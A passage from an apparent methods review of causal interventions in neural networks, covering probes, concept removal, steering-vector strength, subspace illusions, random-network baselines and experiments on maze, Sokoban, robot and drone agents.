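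A readout from a late layer may learn to infer low energy from a coming step towards food, because late layers also prepare the action and a hungry agent usually seeks food. An edit that pushed the agent straight towards food would then pass the check. Researchers can guard against this by testing the readout on states where the action doesn't match the energy level, such as when a hungry agent has no food in reach. They also need to know how easily the readout changes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests this with random directions drawn to match the spread of the network's activations.

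### Removing a variable

Researchers can also remove a variable and see whether the behaviour gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with linguistic properties such as part of speech. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from a model's activations, removed the direction that the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this. Then they measured how the removal affected the model's word predictions.

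If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, each removal replaces the activation h with

h − (w·h)w.

In the earlier example with two activations, the averages were (4, 6) with cheese in view and (1, 2) without it, and the direction between them is (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction turns both averages into (−0.32, 0.24), so they can no longer be used to tell whether cheese is in view. It also erases anything else that varied along that direction.

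Every removal destroys some information, so a model may perform worse afterwards even if it did not rely on the removed property. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by removing the same number of random directions and comparing the results. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property.

Their method assumes that a model cannot use a property if the probe does no better than chance. That is too strong for a linear probe, because the network might store the property in a form that only a more flexible probe could find. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also shows that repeated removal makes random changes to the activations as well as deleting its target. Mean projection and a related method called LEACE are more precise. Mean projection removes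 only the direction between two averages, as in the cheese example.

Removing information tests whether a behaviour needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, which copies activations from another run and tests whether the copied information is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. If a network stores information about energy in two places, removing one copy may not change the agent's behaviour even though patching that copy would.

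### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2024) measures two properties of an edit. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changes its target, and *selectivity* is how well it leaves another variable alone. Both scores come from a validation probe, a readout trained separately from the one used to make the edit.

The probe gives a probability for each value of a variable. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. For an edit meant to give the target a particular value,

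completeness = 1 − distance(probabilities after the edit, certainty in the intended value).

If the edit is meant to remove the variable, the goal is an even spread over its values, which leaves the probe guessing. For a variable that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − distance(after, before) / (largest possible distance from before).

Suppose the validation probe's probability that the invented agent has low energy rises from 0.2 before the edit to 0.9 after it. That is 0.1 short of certainty, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probability of food in view, which should stay at 0.7, falls to 0.56. It has moved by 0.14 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 0.8.

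*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 1.44/1.7 ≈ 0.85. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An edit that changed nothing, for example, would have perfect selectivity and a completeness of 0.2. The arithmetic mean of those scores is 0.6, but the reliability is only 0.33.

Every method that Canby and colleagues tested showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. Edits that set a variable to a new value were more complete and more reliable than edits that removed it. The gap was large even between two otherwise nearly identical methods, which suggests that the kind of edit caused it. Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers but not in later ones. The most reliable edits also had the most consistent effects on the model's output.

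Completeness and selectivity both depend on the probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on most of the language tasks it tests. Two of the methods it compares against, FGSM and PGD, come from research on adversarial examples, where the aim is to make a classifier give the wrong output with a very small change to its input. An edit can likewise change a probe's output without changing what later layers compute, and the same edit may well work on another probe trained on similar data. Selectivity covers only the variables that someone has trained a probe for.

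### A questionnaire as the check: Fan's priming study

Psychologists sometimes induce gratitude by asking people to write about a time they felt it. Fan tested whether editing a language model's activations with a steering vector can replace the writing. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered a questionnaire as each of 100 personas based on real survey participants.

In the written version, the model wrote about either an experience of gratitude (the prime) or a morning routine (the baseline), then answered a questionnaire. In the injected version, it answered the same questionnaire without writing first, while Fan added the vector at three middle layers, with strengths from 1.8 to 3.9. Another condition had neither writing nor vector. The check was a set of three questions about the intensity of the emotion, answered on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire also measured elevation,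 a closely related feeling of being uplifted.

| Condition | Gratitude check | Elevation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about a morning routine | 3.75 | 3.12 |
| Wrote about gratitude | 4.85 | 3.70 |
| No writing, no vector | 3.85 | 3.51 |
| Vector, strength 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 |
| Vector, strength 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Vector, strength 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Vector, strength 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 |

The manipulation check rises with the vector's strength and reaches the level of the written prime at a strength of about 2.7 (95% interval 2.5 to 2.8). At that strength, linear interpolation between the neighbouring strengths gives a score of about 4.8 for elevation, a related feeling, which is more than a point above the written prime. Relative to the condition with no vector, the vector raises the check by 1.0 and elevation by about 1.3. Writing about gratitude raised them by 1.1 and 0.58 relative to its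 own baseline. The two interventions have similar effects on the check but differ about twofold in their effects on elevation, which is good evidence that they do not put the model in the same state.

In the second domain, the exercise about control, no tested injection strength matched the written prime. Reported control was 3.90 after the writing and already down to 3.14 at the weakest injection. A match may exist at some strength below 1.8.

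The condition with neither writing nor vector turned out to be essential. In the second domain, it produced an average fatigue score of 2.65, practically the same as the written prime's 2.64 and well above the written baseline's 2.21. Dropping the writing task was enough to produce the whole difference. Without this condition, Fan might have credited the vector with an effect of the changed procedure. (The fatigue questions ask about recalling and describing an event, which the model had not done.)

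Strong injections also left some runs without usable questionnaire answers. At a strength of 3.9, the share of runs with usable answers fell to 72% for gratitude and 77% for control. In a pilot at 4.5, the first persona scored a perfect 7.00 on the check, and then the model stopped producing usable answers. By the check alone, 4.5 would have seemed the most successful strength. The averages at 3.9 exclude the failed runs, and dropping runs after an intervention can bias the results. Fan chose the range of strengths from this pilot, whose three personas also appear in the main study, and therefore treats the figure of 2.7 as approximate.

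It remains uncertain what the vector changed. A general push towards higher ratings would raise both gratitude and elevation, but it would not explain the second domain, where reported control fell as fatigue rose. The vector may instead carry the *topic* of gratitude. A classifier that used only the words in the training texts could tell the gratitude texts from the morning routines perfectly, so a vector built from the same texts need not contain any feeling. Reversing the vector also barely changed the gratitude score (3.75, compared with 3.85 without a vector), which makes sense if the opposite end of the vector represents morning routines rather than ingratitude.

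### Searches that produce their own evidence

The vectors so far came from averaging examples. Researchers can also search for a direction, as in *distributed alignment search* (DAS), by adjusting it until the edit produces the output they want. DAS is powerful, but researchers can no longer count that output as independent evidence that they found the target.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured the problem on 29 grammar tasks. In one of them, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The edit takes the activations from the first sentence and replaces their component along a direction a, of length 1, with the component from the second:

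h′ = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁)·a]a.

If *a* carries grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". The researchers measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the two words. They used DAS to learn a direction from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others.

Fresh examples cannot reveal whether the direction carries number or just pushes the output towards "are". Arora and colleagues therefore added a *control task*. They kept the same sentences but replaced the two correct words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for one group and "give" for the other. The model has no reason to link the grammar to these words, so an edit that can make it do so must be creating the link. They subtract the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and call the difference selectivity, which is not the same measure as Canby and colleagues' score. These are the averages for a model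 with one billion parameters:

| How the researchers found the direction | Effect on the real task | After subtracting the control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| At random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the largest effect on the real task, but less than a third of it remained after the subtraction, and the linear probe then scored higher. A score can rise after the subtraction if the edit pushes the arbitrary words the wrong way. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from seeing the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS had an effect on a newly initialised network that had not yet learned any grammar. Wu and colleagues (2023) had earlier also found substantial effects on random networks, using a variant of DAS.

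### The subspace illusion

A search can go wrong in a fully trained network too, even when the edited output is exactly right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example, with the invented agent's energy put in, has three activations:

- h₁ equals the energy level, but no later layer uses it.
- h₂ is always 0, although later layers would respond to it.
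- h₃ equals the energy level, and later layers use it.

The network's output is 2h₂ + h₃. In normal operation this is just the energy level, which the network takes entirely from h₃.

Suppose the agent's energy is 0.8 and the researchers want it to act as if the level were 0.4. The activations are (0.8, 0, 0.8) in the run they edit and (0.4, 0, 0.4) in the run they copy from. A search proposes the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃ at all. Copying along it gives

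(0.8, 0, 0.8) + (−0.2, −0.2, 0) = (0.6, −0.2, 0.8).

The output is now 2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 = 0.4, as the researchers wanted. But h₃, the only activation through which energy normally affects the agent, is still 0.8. The edit measured the difference in energy at h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and used that difference to change h₂, which normally does nothing. A readout trained on h₁ would even show a fall in energy. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, and found examples in language models that were recalling facts or identifying which person a sentence referred to.

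The proposed test splits the direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they use, then repeats the edit with only the second part. In the example, the second part is h₂ alone. Since h₂ is 0 in both runs, copying it changes nothing, and the effect disappears.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject explanations that both sides would accept. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its edits, not to the search for directions itself.

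The reply is a good reason not to treat the split as conclusive, but it does not refute the three-activation example, in which the edit produces the right output by a route that the unedited network never takes. That may not matter to researchers who want to know only whether they can control the agent. But anyone who claims that low energy normally causes food-seeking has to show that the edit uses the normal route, which matching outputs cannot show.

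### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can expose some false findings by running the same analysis on a network that cannot contain what they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time indicated that parts of its brain responded. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, yet a probe could predict from its activations, with better than trivial accuracy, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

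This happens because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The invented agent receives its energy level as an input, so a policy with random weights would probably carry that information too, and a readout might well estimate it accurately. An accurate energy readout is therefore not evidence that the policy learned to represent energy during training.

Researchers can test a finding by running the whole analysis on many copies of the network with randomised weights and counting how often those copies do as well as the trained network. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, some findings disappear and many effects shrink considerably. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network, shuffle the labels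 or use a partly trained copy, depending on which rival explanation they want to test.

The paper calls this a low bar, and the subspace illusion shows why. An edit could easily work better on the trained network than on random copies and still act through the wrong pathway. Large networks often have several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so several incompatible explanations may all pass this test.

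### Activations outside their natural range

In the three-activation example, the clue was that h₂ took the value −0.2, although it is always 0 when the network runs normally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) studies such departures in general and finds that common interventions often push activations away from the values the network produces on its own. Some departures are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect the behaviour. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive. The example contains both kinds, since the change in h₁ has no effect and the change in h₂ produces the whole result.

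Checking each activation against its own usual range will catch h₂, but it can miss unnatural combinations. After the edit, h₁ is 0.6 and h₃ is 0.8. Both values are ordinary for an energy level, but in normal operation the two are always equal. A better check treats the activations as a single vector, measures the distance from the edited vector to the nearest one produced in unedited runs, and compares this with the usual distance between vectors from unedited runs. Grant and colleagues also add a penalty to the search to keep the edited activations closer to natural ones.

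A readout is least trustworthy when an edit produces activations far from any in the unedited runs, because a linear readout applies the same rule to every vector, however unusual. If the energy edit does this, the fall of 0.40 is an extrapolation.

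## Experiments on agents trained in games and simulators

A game or simulator stores the true state of its world, so researchers can look up where the cheese is or whether a robot is still upright. They can also build two situations that differ in a single respect. Checking an edit also requires a readout of what the policy represents, which the stored state does not include.

### Moving the cheese inside the maze network

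Mini and colleagues studied a layer of the maze policy with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. They picked out, by eye, 11 channels that respond at the cheese's location. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze, the donor, and copied the 11 channels' activations into its run on another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a donor with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different its walls are. A donor with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent.

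The donor with the cheese in the same place is an unusually good placebo. It disturbs the same channels with activations the network produces naturally, but leaves the cheese's location unchanged. Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Across 200 mazes, donors with the cheese elsewhere changed that action in 40% of cases, and donors with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. Most of the effect therefore depends on where the cheese is, but the channels must also carry other information, perhaps the layout of nearby walls.

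A second comparison covered every free square of 30 mazes and added a set of 11 other channels, chosen at random. The figures are the average change in the action probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Donor has cheese in the same place | Donor has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Placing the donor's cheese at a random location adds 0.38 points for the cheese-tracking channels but makes little difference for the others. Comparing the channels using only the right-hand column would attribute 1.26 − 0.54 = 0.72 points to the cheese's location, almost twice as much. That estimate is too high because the cheese-tracking channels disturb the policy more than the others do even when the cheese's location is unchanged. Mini and colleagues concede that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong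 influence on the agent's actions.

All four figures are small, partly because the average includes many corridor squares where the agent has little to decide. The copying may also be flawed. In the second comparison, as the paper describes it, each channel is copied from its own donor maze. With random locations, the 11 channels could then indicate 11 different places, and these conflicting signals might account for some of the extra 0.38 points.

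Mini and colleagues also compared their edits with real cheese. They measured how readily the agent walks to a chosen square by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead there, so two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 score √0.36 = 0.6. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after they edited one channel and 0.695 after they edited all 11. Real cheese on the target square gave a higher score than either edit, so they infer that other parts of the network track the cheese too. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because raising one activation per channel only crudely imitates how the channel responds to cheese.

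### Writing a plan into a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent with no built-in model of the game had learned to plan. The agent's memory has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. The researchers trained probes to predict from one square's 32 numbers whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. Other probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square.

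Each probe has one vector for each possible answer, either a direction or "never". The researchers edited the agent's plan by adding one of these vectors to a square's numbers. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution, in which the unedited agent takes the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent moved onto that square or pushed the box off it.

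An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole puzzle by the long route. This is a demanding criterion, because a merely confused agent would probably get stuck. For the placebo, Bush and colleagues used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
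| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors work surprisingly often. One likely reason is that they are added to the same squares as the trained vectors, so they share the treatment's choice of where to interfere. Adding almost any vector to the short route may be enough to steer the agent away from it. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and edited only the long one, success fell, especially for the agent's own route, so interference with the short route accounts for much of the success there.

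The random vectors also vary widely in their success rates. At layer 3, the five random probes averaged a 27.8% success rate on the agent's route, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since no success rate can fall below zero, at least one of the five must have reached about 70%. Five draws are too few to establish how a typical random vector behaves. The result for boxes at layer 3 is much clearer, because the random probes there averaged 4.1% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

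Even a perfect random control would not rule out that the vector for "never" partly means "wall". The agent can never step onto a wall, so every wall square has the label "never". If the vector does partly mean "wall", the edit would change the agent's representation of the board, and the agent would replan around an obstacle that isn't there. That would still suggest that the agent plans, but it would not show that the researchers had edited the plan itself. A separate readout for walls could help show whether the edit changed the plan or the agent's representation of the board.

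As a manipulation check, Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan four steps into an edited run, and they show examples in which the plan now follows the long route. This result is almost guaranteed on the edited squares, because they decoded the plan with the same vectors they had added. It is more informative on the later squares of the long route, where they had added no vectors.

All these results use the trained vectors at their original length. Much weaker or much stronger edits succeeded less often. Editing more squares along the long route raised the success rate at low strengths but lowered it at high ones, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations leaving their normal range.

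An edit that makes an agent better at its task is harder to explain as disruption. Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels in which a tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The unedited agent fails all of them, but it solves the vast majority if it must wait a few steps before moving, which gives the network time to revise its plan. Adding the right plan vectors lets the agent solve such levels without waiting.

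Even here a placebo is necessary, since anything that prevents the first push might help. At layer 2, vectors for the agent's own movement were highly successful, but vectors for the box's movement did no better than random ones. (Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs with their rotations and reflections, so it contains less independent evidence than the number suggests.)

### What happens after the first changed action

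A policy forms a closed loop with its environment, because each action changes the next observation, which affects the next action. Once an edit to the policy changes one action, the edited and unedited agents receive different observations. Every later difference in their behavior then combines the edit's effect on the policy with the effect of being in a different state. The same problem arises when a language model writes a long answer, because each token becomes part of its later input.

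Suppose the invented foraging agent starts at a fork. It turns left in half of its runs and finds food in view, and in the other half it turns right and sees none. As before, it seeks food 80% of the time with food in view and 40% without, which averages 60%. Now suppose an edit makes the agent turn left in 75% of runs and does nothing else. Food-seeking rises to

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

The edit has added 10 points without changing how the agent responds to food, or to hunger.

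Whether this is an error depends on the question. Researchers who want to know what an edited agent will do over a whole episode should report the 10 points. But the 10 points are not evidence that the edit made the agent hungrier.

The gap between two runs can also shrink. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, measured this for recurrent policies, which carry a hidden state from each step to the next as a kind of memory. They ran a policy twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and tracked the distance δ between the two runs, counting both the hidden state and the state of the environment. Their indicator is the average of

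ln(δ at the next step / δ now).

A negative value means the runs converge, and a positive value means they drift apart. If the gap shrinks by 10% at every step, the indicator is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and 12% of the gap remains after 20 steps. The trained policies mostly had negative values once their behaviour had settled into a routine, while randomly initialised networks had positive values.

When a policy recovers this readily, a brief edit may change several actions without changing how the episode ends. A researcher who compared only the final outcomes would then wrongly conclude that the edited variable had no effect.

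### Pairing runs with shared seeds

Besides starting the edited and unedited runs from the same state, researchers can give them the same random numbers, usually by setting the same seed. The two runs are then identical until the edit first changes an action, so researchers can identify the exact step where that happens.

Sharing random numbers also removes much of the noise. Suppose the policy turns left with probability 0.5, and an edit raises this to 0.75. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and turns the agent left if the number is below that probability. If the original and edited runs use the same number, their actions differ only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.75, which happens 25% of the time. With separate numbers, the actions would differ half the time whether or not the edit changed the probability.

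Shared seeds work less well once the runs diverge. If one agent reaches food and the program draws a random number to place the next piece, every later draw in that run shifts by one place. A number used to move a threat in one run may then be used to select an action in the other. Researchers can prevent this by using a separate stream of random numbers for each purpose. Even then, pairing does not make the later observations equal, and paired runs would still show a rise of 10 points at the fork.

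### Single-step tests on recorded states

Researchers can keep an edit from changing which states the agent visits by recording states from an unedited run, applying the edit to each one, and computing what the policy would do next without carrying it out. Mini and colleagues' comparison across all free squares does this, since it uses the action probabilities at each square without moving the agent.

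*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined single-step tests with full runs on a simulated walking robot. The controller has 3,609 internal units, named after fruit fly neurons, and updates the robot's joint targets 50 times a second. The researchers recorded 252 states from 21 walks on seven types of terrain at three speeds. At each state, they replaced one thing and measured the largest change in any of the 15 outputs.

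| What they replaced | Median change |
|---|---|
| Depth image, with one of three artificial patterns | 0 |
| Memory of the branch that processes depth, with zeros | 0 |
| Body readings and movement command, with zeros | 1.507 |
| Memory of the main controller, with zeros | 2.436 |

(The last figure leaves out the first step of each walk, when the memory is zero anyway.)

The first two changes were exactly zero in all 252 states because the depth branch was sending nothing to the rest of the controller. The logs show no output from it in any of the 37,785 updates during normal walking. However, the robot had received a blank depth image throughout. The depth branch also has its own memory, so a real image might need to persist for several steps before the branch responded, and a single-step test cannot detect such a delay. The result shows that the branch did nothing in these walks, but not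 that the controller cannot use depth.

Guan and colleagues also tested the main controller in closed loop, repeating the 21 walks with its memory cleared before every update. The intact controller had succeeded in 19 walks. With its memory cleared, it succeeded in none, and every run ended between 1.14 and 1.30 seconds after the start. Clearing the memory changes the commands immediately, as the single-step test shows, and the robot cannot stay up when the memory is cleared at every update.

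It is tempting to conclude that the robot needs to remember what it has just done. Guan and colleagues point out that clearing the memory also removes the influence of the units on one another, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The update rule suggests a third possibility. For each unit,

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × response to the current input,

where α lies between about 0.15 and 0.71. Take a unit with α = 0.3 and a steady response of 1. Left alone, its state settles at 1. If the researchers clear it before every update, it never gets above 0.3. The signal to the joints would shrink by more than two thirds even if the memory held nothing useful, and the robot might fall because its commands were too weak.

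A fairer placebo would fill the memory with a state of normal size but the wrong content, such as one recorded at a different moment of the same walk. If the robot still fell, weak commands could not explain the fall.

### Transplanting a memory

In a recurrent policy, an edit that lasts several steps changes both the agent's position and its memory, and either change could explain what the agent does next. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) study a practical version of this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. Their policy controls the turn rate of a simulated drone that flies at constant speed and must avoid other aircraft, which it observes only intermittently. Occasionally a supervisor, such as a pilot or a collision-avoidance system, takes over the steering. The policy's memory keeps updating during the override,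 but from observations along a path that the policy did not choose.

Conrad and colleagues found that after an override, the drone was more likely to collide and readouts recovered less information about the task from its memory. They suggest that the altered memory prolongs the disruption by changing the drone's actions, which change its path and therefore the next memory updates. The poorer readouts alone do not establish this, because an override may leave the drone among unfamiliar traffic, where its situation would be harder to decode even from an unaltered memory.

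A transplant can separate position from memory. Researchers fly the same mission twice, with and without the override, and pause both flights at the moment when the policy regains control. They then combine either position with either memory and let all four versions fly on. These collision rates are invented:

| | Memory from the uninterrupted flight | Memory from the interrupted flight |
|---|---|---|
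| Position from the uninterrupted flight | 4% | 5% |
| Position from the interrupted flight | 8% | 10% |

The interruption adds 6 points in total. Changing the position alone adds 4, and changing the memory alone adds 1. The remaining point appears only when both change, so the altered memory does more harm at the position where the override left the drone.

Transplanting memories between the two flights also creates a mismatch that neither original flight had, because each memory reflects traffic as it looked from another position. In the displaced drone, this mismatch could cause collisions and make the interrupted memory seem less harmful than it is. Researchers can estimate the harm from the mismatch by exchanging memories between two *uninterrupted* flights that are as far apart as the original pair. They should also do a sham transplant, in which they copy a flight's own memory back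 into it. If this changes the flight at all, the copying is faulty.

Conrad and colleagues also redesigned the memory, training three policies that receive information about interruptions. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard recurrent policy, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. This supports their explanation, though less directly than a transplant would, because the new policy may also have learned to fly better from unusual positions.

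Li and colleagues transplanted memories into agents that all began the maze afresh, so position could not explain the results. Their agent moves through a 10×10 maze and sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it. It attempts the same maze many times and keeps its hidden state between attempts. An agent with a blank memory typically takes about 250 steps to settle on the best route.

The researchers first looked for the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. They then took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, randomised some of its dimensions, and gave it to an agent at the start of the maze.

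| Hidden state at the start | Typical number of steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Blank | 250 |
| Copied from a settled agent | 50 |
| Copied, with only the path-related dimensions kept and the rest randomised | 50 |
| Copied, with only the path-related dimensions randomised | 250 |

The last two rows serve as controls for each other. Randomising the unrelated dimensions did no visible harm, so noise in the hidden state is not enough by itself to slow the agent. When the path-related dimensions were randomised, the agent became only as slow as one that had never seen the maze. It apparently lost what it knew about this maze but kept its ability to explore, which general damage would not easily explain.

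However, the two kinds of noise may not have been equally disruptive. If the hidden state normally varies a lot along the path-related directions and hardly at all along the others, noise in the others may have had little effect. A better comparison would randomise unrelated directions along which the state varies just as much. The policy's tendency to recover from disturbances could also have erased the noise in the unrelated directions within a few steps. Li and colleagues ran this test on only one combination of task, network and training method, although they analysed several.

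The researchers tested whether the correlation between the hidden states and the agent's path was a by-product of the agent's actions. They generated 10,000 sequences of random hidden states, adjusted so that each sequence produced the same actions as the real agent. The correlation with the path collapsed after three dimensions, while in the trained agents it stayed above 0.7 for ten, so the actions alone cannot explain it. However, the random states did not depend on the agent's observations, so an untrained network that received the real observations would have been a stricter control.

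### When the behaviour changes the controller variable

In a closed loop, an agent's behaviour may change the variable that researchers are trying to control. Hayes built foraging agents with spiking networks whose excitability depends partly on their energy level. He calls this allostatic modulation, after *allostasis*, the regulation of a body by preparing for its needs before they arise. After training, he perturbed this modulation and other parts of the agents, such as their memory and contact sensor. He reports that the perturbations altered the agents' behaviour, the information in their internal states about later success, or both.

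Energy in this task rises when an agent eats and falls when it touches a threat. A perturbation that changes how the agent forages will therefore change its energy, and the energy feeds back into the modulation. Suppose, in a simpler agent, that

modulation = gain × (1 − energy).

With a gain of 1 and an energy level of 0.6, the modulation is 0.4. The researchers halve the gain, and the modulation drops to 0.2. The agent then eats less, and its energy falls to 0.2, which returns the modulation to its original value, 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. A check at the end of the run would miss the change, as it would with an agent that has eaten and recovered, but a check at the start would overstate the intervention's average strength.

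Logging the modulation at every step would reveal this feedback loop. To prevent it, researchers can record the energy level in an unperturbed run and feed those values into the modulation of the perturbed agent, step by step. The perturbed agent's modulation then no longer matches its real energy, so the experiment tests only what the gain does when the energy signal is the same as in the unperturbed run.

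The loop can also change how long an agent is observed. An episode in Hayes's task ends after 40 steps, or earlier if the agent eats all three pieces of food or runs out of energy. His main measure of success requires an agent to eat everything, touch threats fewer than three times, and succeed in at least half of its attempts to eat. A perturbed agent that starves after 15 steps has had less time to touch threats, so it may well count as safer than an agent that survived. Guan and colleagues note a similar problem with their measure of walking speed, which covers a shorter period when the robot falls.

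Dropping the short runs would bias the comparison, as does dropping runs that fail a manipulation check. Researchers can instead compare the agents over an early period that every run completed and report survival, threat contacts and eating separately.

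## Choosing the strength of an intervention without using the outcome

Bush and colleagues wrote a plan into a Sokoban agent by adding vectors to its activations. The agent followed the plan less often when the added vectors were much weaker or much stronger than the originals. Most edits to activations involve a similar choice of strength, which creates a risk of *circular calibration*. This means trying many strengths, keeping the one that changes the behaviour most, and then reporting that the behaviour changed.

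### How the search creates an effect

In the earlier example of an energy edit that does nothing, the best of ten strengths showed an average rise of 7.7 points, with a standard error of 5 points for each measurement. To see where such a figure comes from, let Φ(x) be the probability that one measurement falls below x standard errors. If the n measurements are independent, the probability that all of them fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. The best of them therefore has an even chance of exceeding the x for which

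Φ(x)ⁿ = 0.5.

For n = 10, this gives Φ(x) = 0.933, so x = 1.5. That is a rise of 7.5 points, slightly below the average. Searching over layers as well makes the false effect larger.

| Settings tried | Typical best result | Chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 10 strengths | 7.5 points | 40% |
| 10 strengths at each of 8 layers | 11.9 points | 98% |

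The false rise is often a little smaller in real searches, because the measurements share some of their noise. If the researchers compare all ten strengths with the same set of unedited runs, and that set has as many runs as each strength does, the average false rise falls from 7.7 points to about 5.4.

Neuroscientists make the same mistake when they use one set of data both to find the responsive part of a brain and to measure its response. Kriegeskorte, Simmons et al. (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They found at least one case in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. In one demonstration, they selected brain locations that responded differently to different conditions, then used the activity there to infer which task a person was doing. They were right more than 90% of the time, but got equivalent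 results with random numbers.

In that demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues trained their classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. This common safeguard did not help because they had chosen the brain locations using all the runs. When they corrected this, the accuracy for the task fell to chance, and the accuracy for the type of object the person was looking at fell to about 75%, which was still significant. Researchers would make the equivalent mistake with a network if they chose an intervention strength using every episode and only then set some episodes aside for testing.

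Choosing the strength using a different but related measure can also bias the result. In 100 simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected locations that were more active in condition A than in condition D, then compared A with B, whose true effects were equal. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of the simulations. Energy researchers who chose a strength by how often the agent *eats* would similarly inflate its estimated effect on how often the agent *seeks* food.

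### What fresh data cannot correct

The usual remedy is to choose the strength on one set of data and measure the effect on another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a language model's tendency to agree with its user), tunes each vector's strength on half of the questions, then fixes it for the test. The separation is incomplete because 12–15% of the test questions were also used for tuning, but it removes most of the advantage a strength could gain by luck.

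Fresh data does not remove a side path, however. Suppose that at every strength from 1 upwards, the invented agent's energy edit raises food-seeking by 15 points through energy. The edit also disrupts the policy, which adds 5 points at strength 1 and 20 at strength 3. Researchers who choose the strength with the largest rise will pick strength 3, where disruption accounts for more than half of the 35 points. New episodes will show the same 35-point rise because the edit disrupts the policy in those episodes too.

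*What Would Falsify It?* edits a language model's activations and looks for changes in the model's explanation of its own answer. The text often stays exactly the same, because a small shift in probabilities does not change which word is most likely. The study forbids strengthening the edit to make the text change, because this would be "a search over strengths".

### The units of dose

Researchers who fix an intervention's strength before looking at the outcome have to state it in some unit, and the choice of unit determines what is held constant.

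| Unit of dose | What it fixes | What can still differ at the same dose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, c | The number that multiplies the vector | The vector's length |
| Vector length | How far the activation moves | How large that move is for this activation |
| Fraction of the activation's length | The relative size of the move | The direction of the move and the response of later layers |
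| Rotation angle | How far the activation turns | The activation's new length and the response of later layers |
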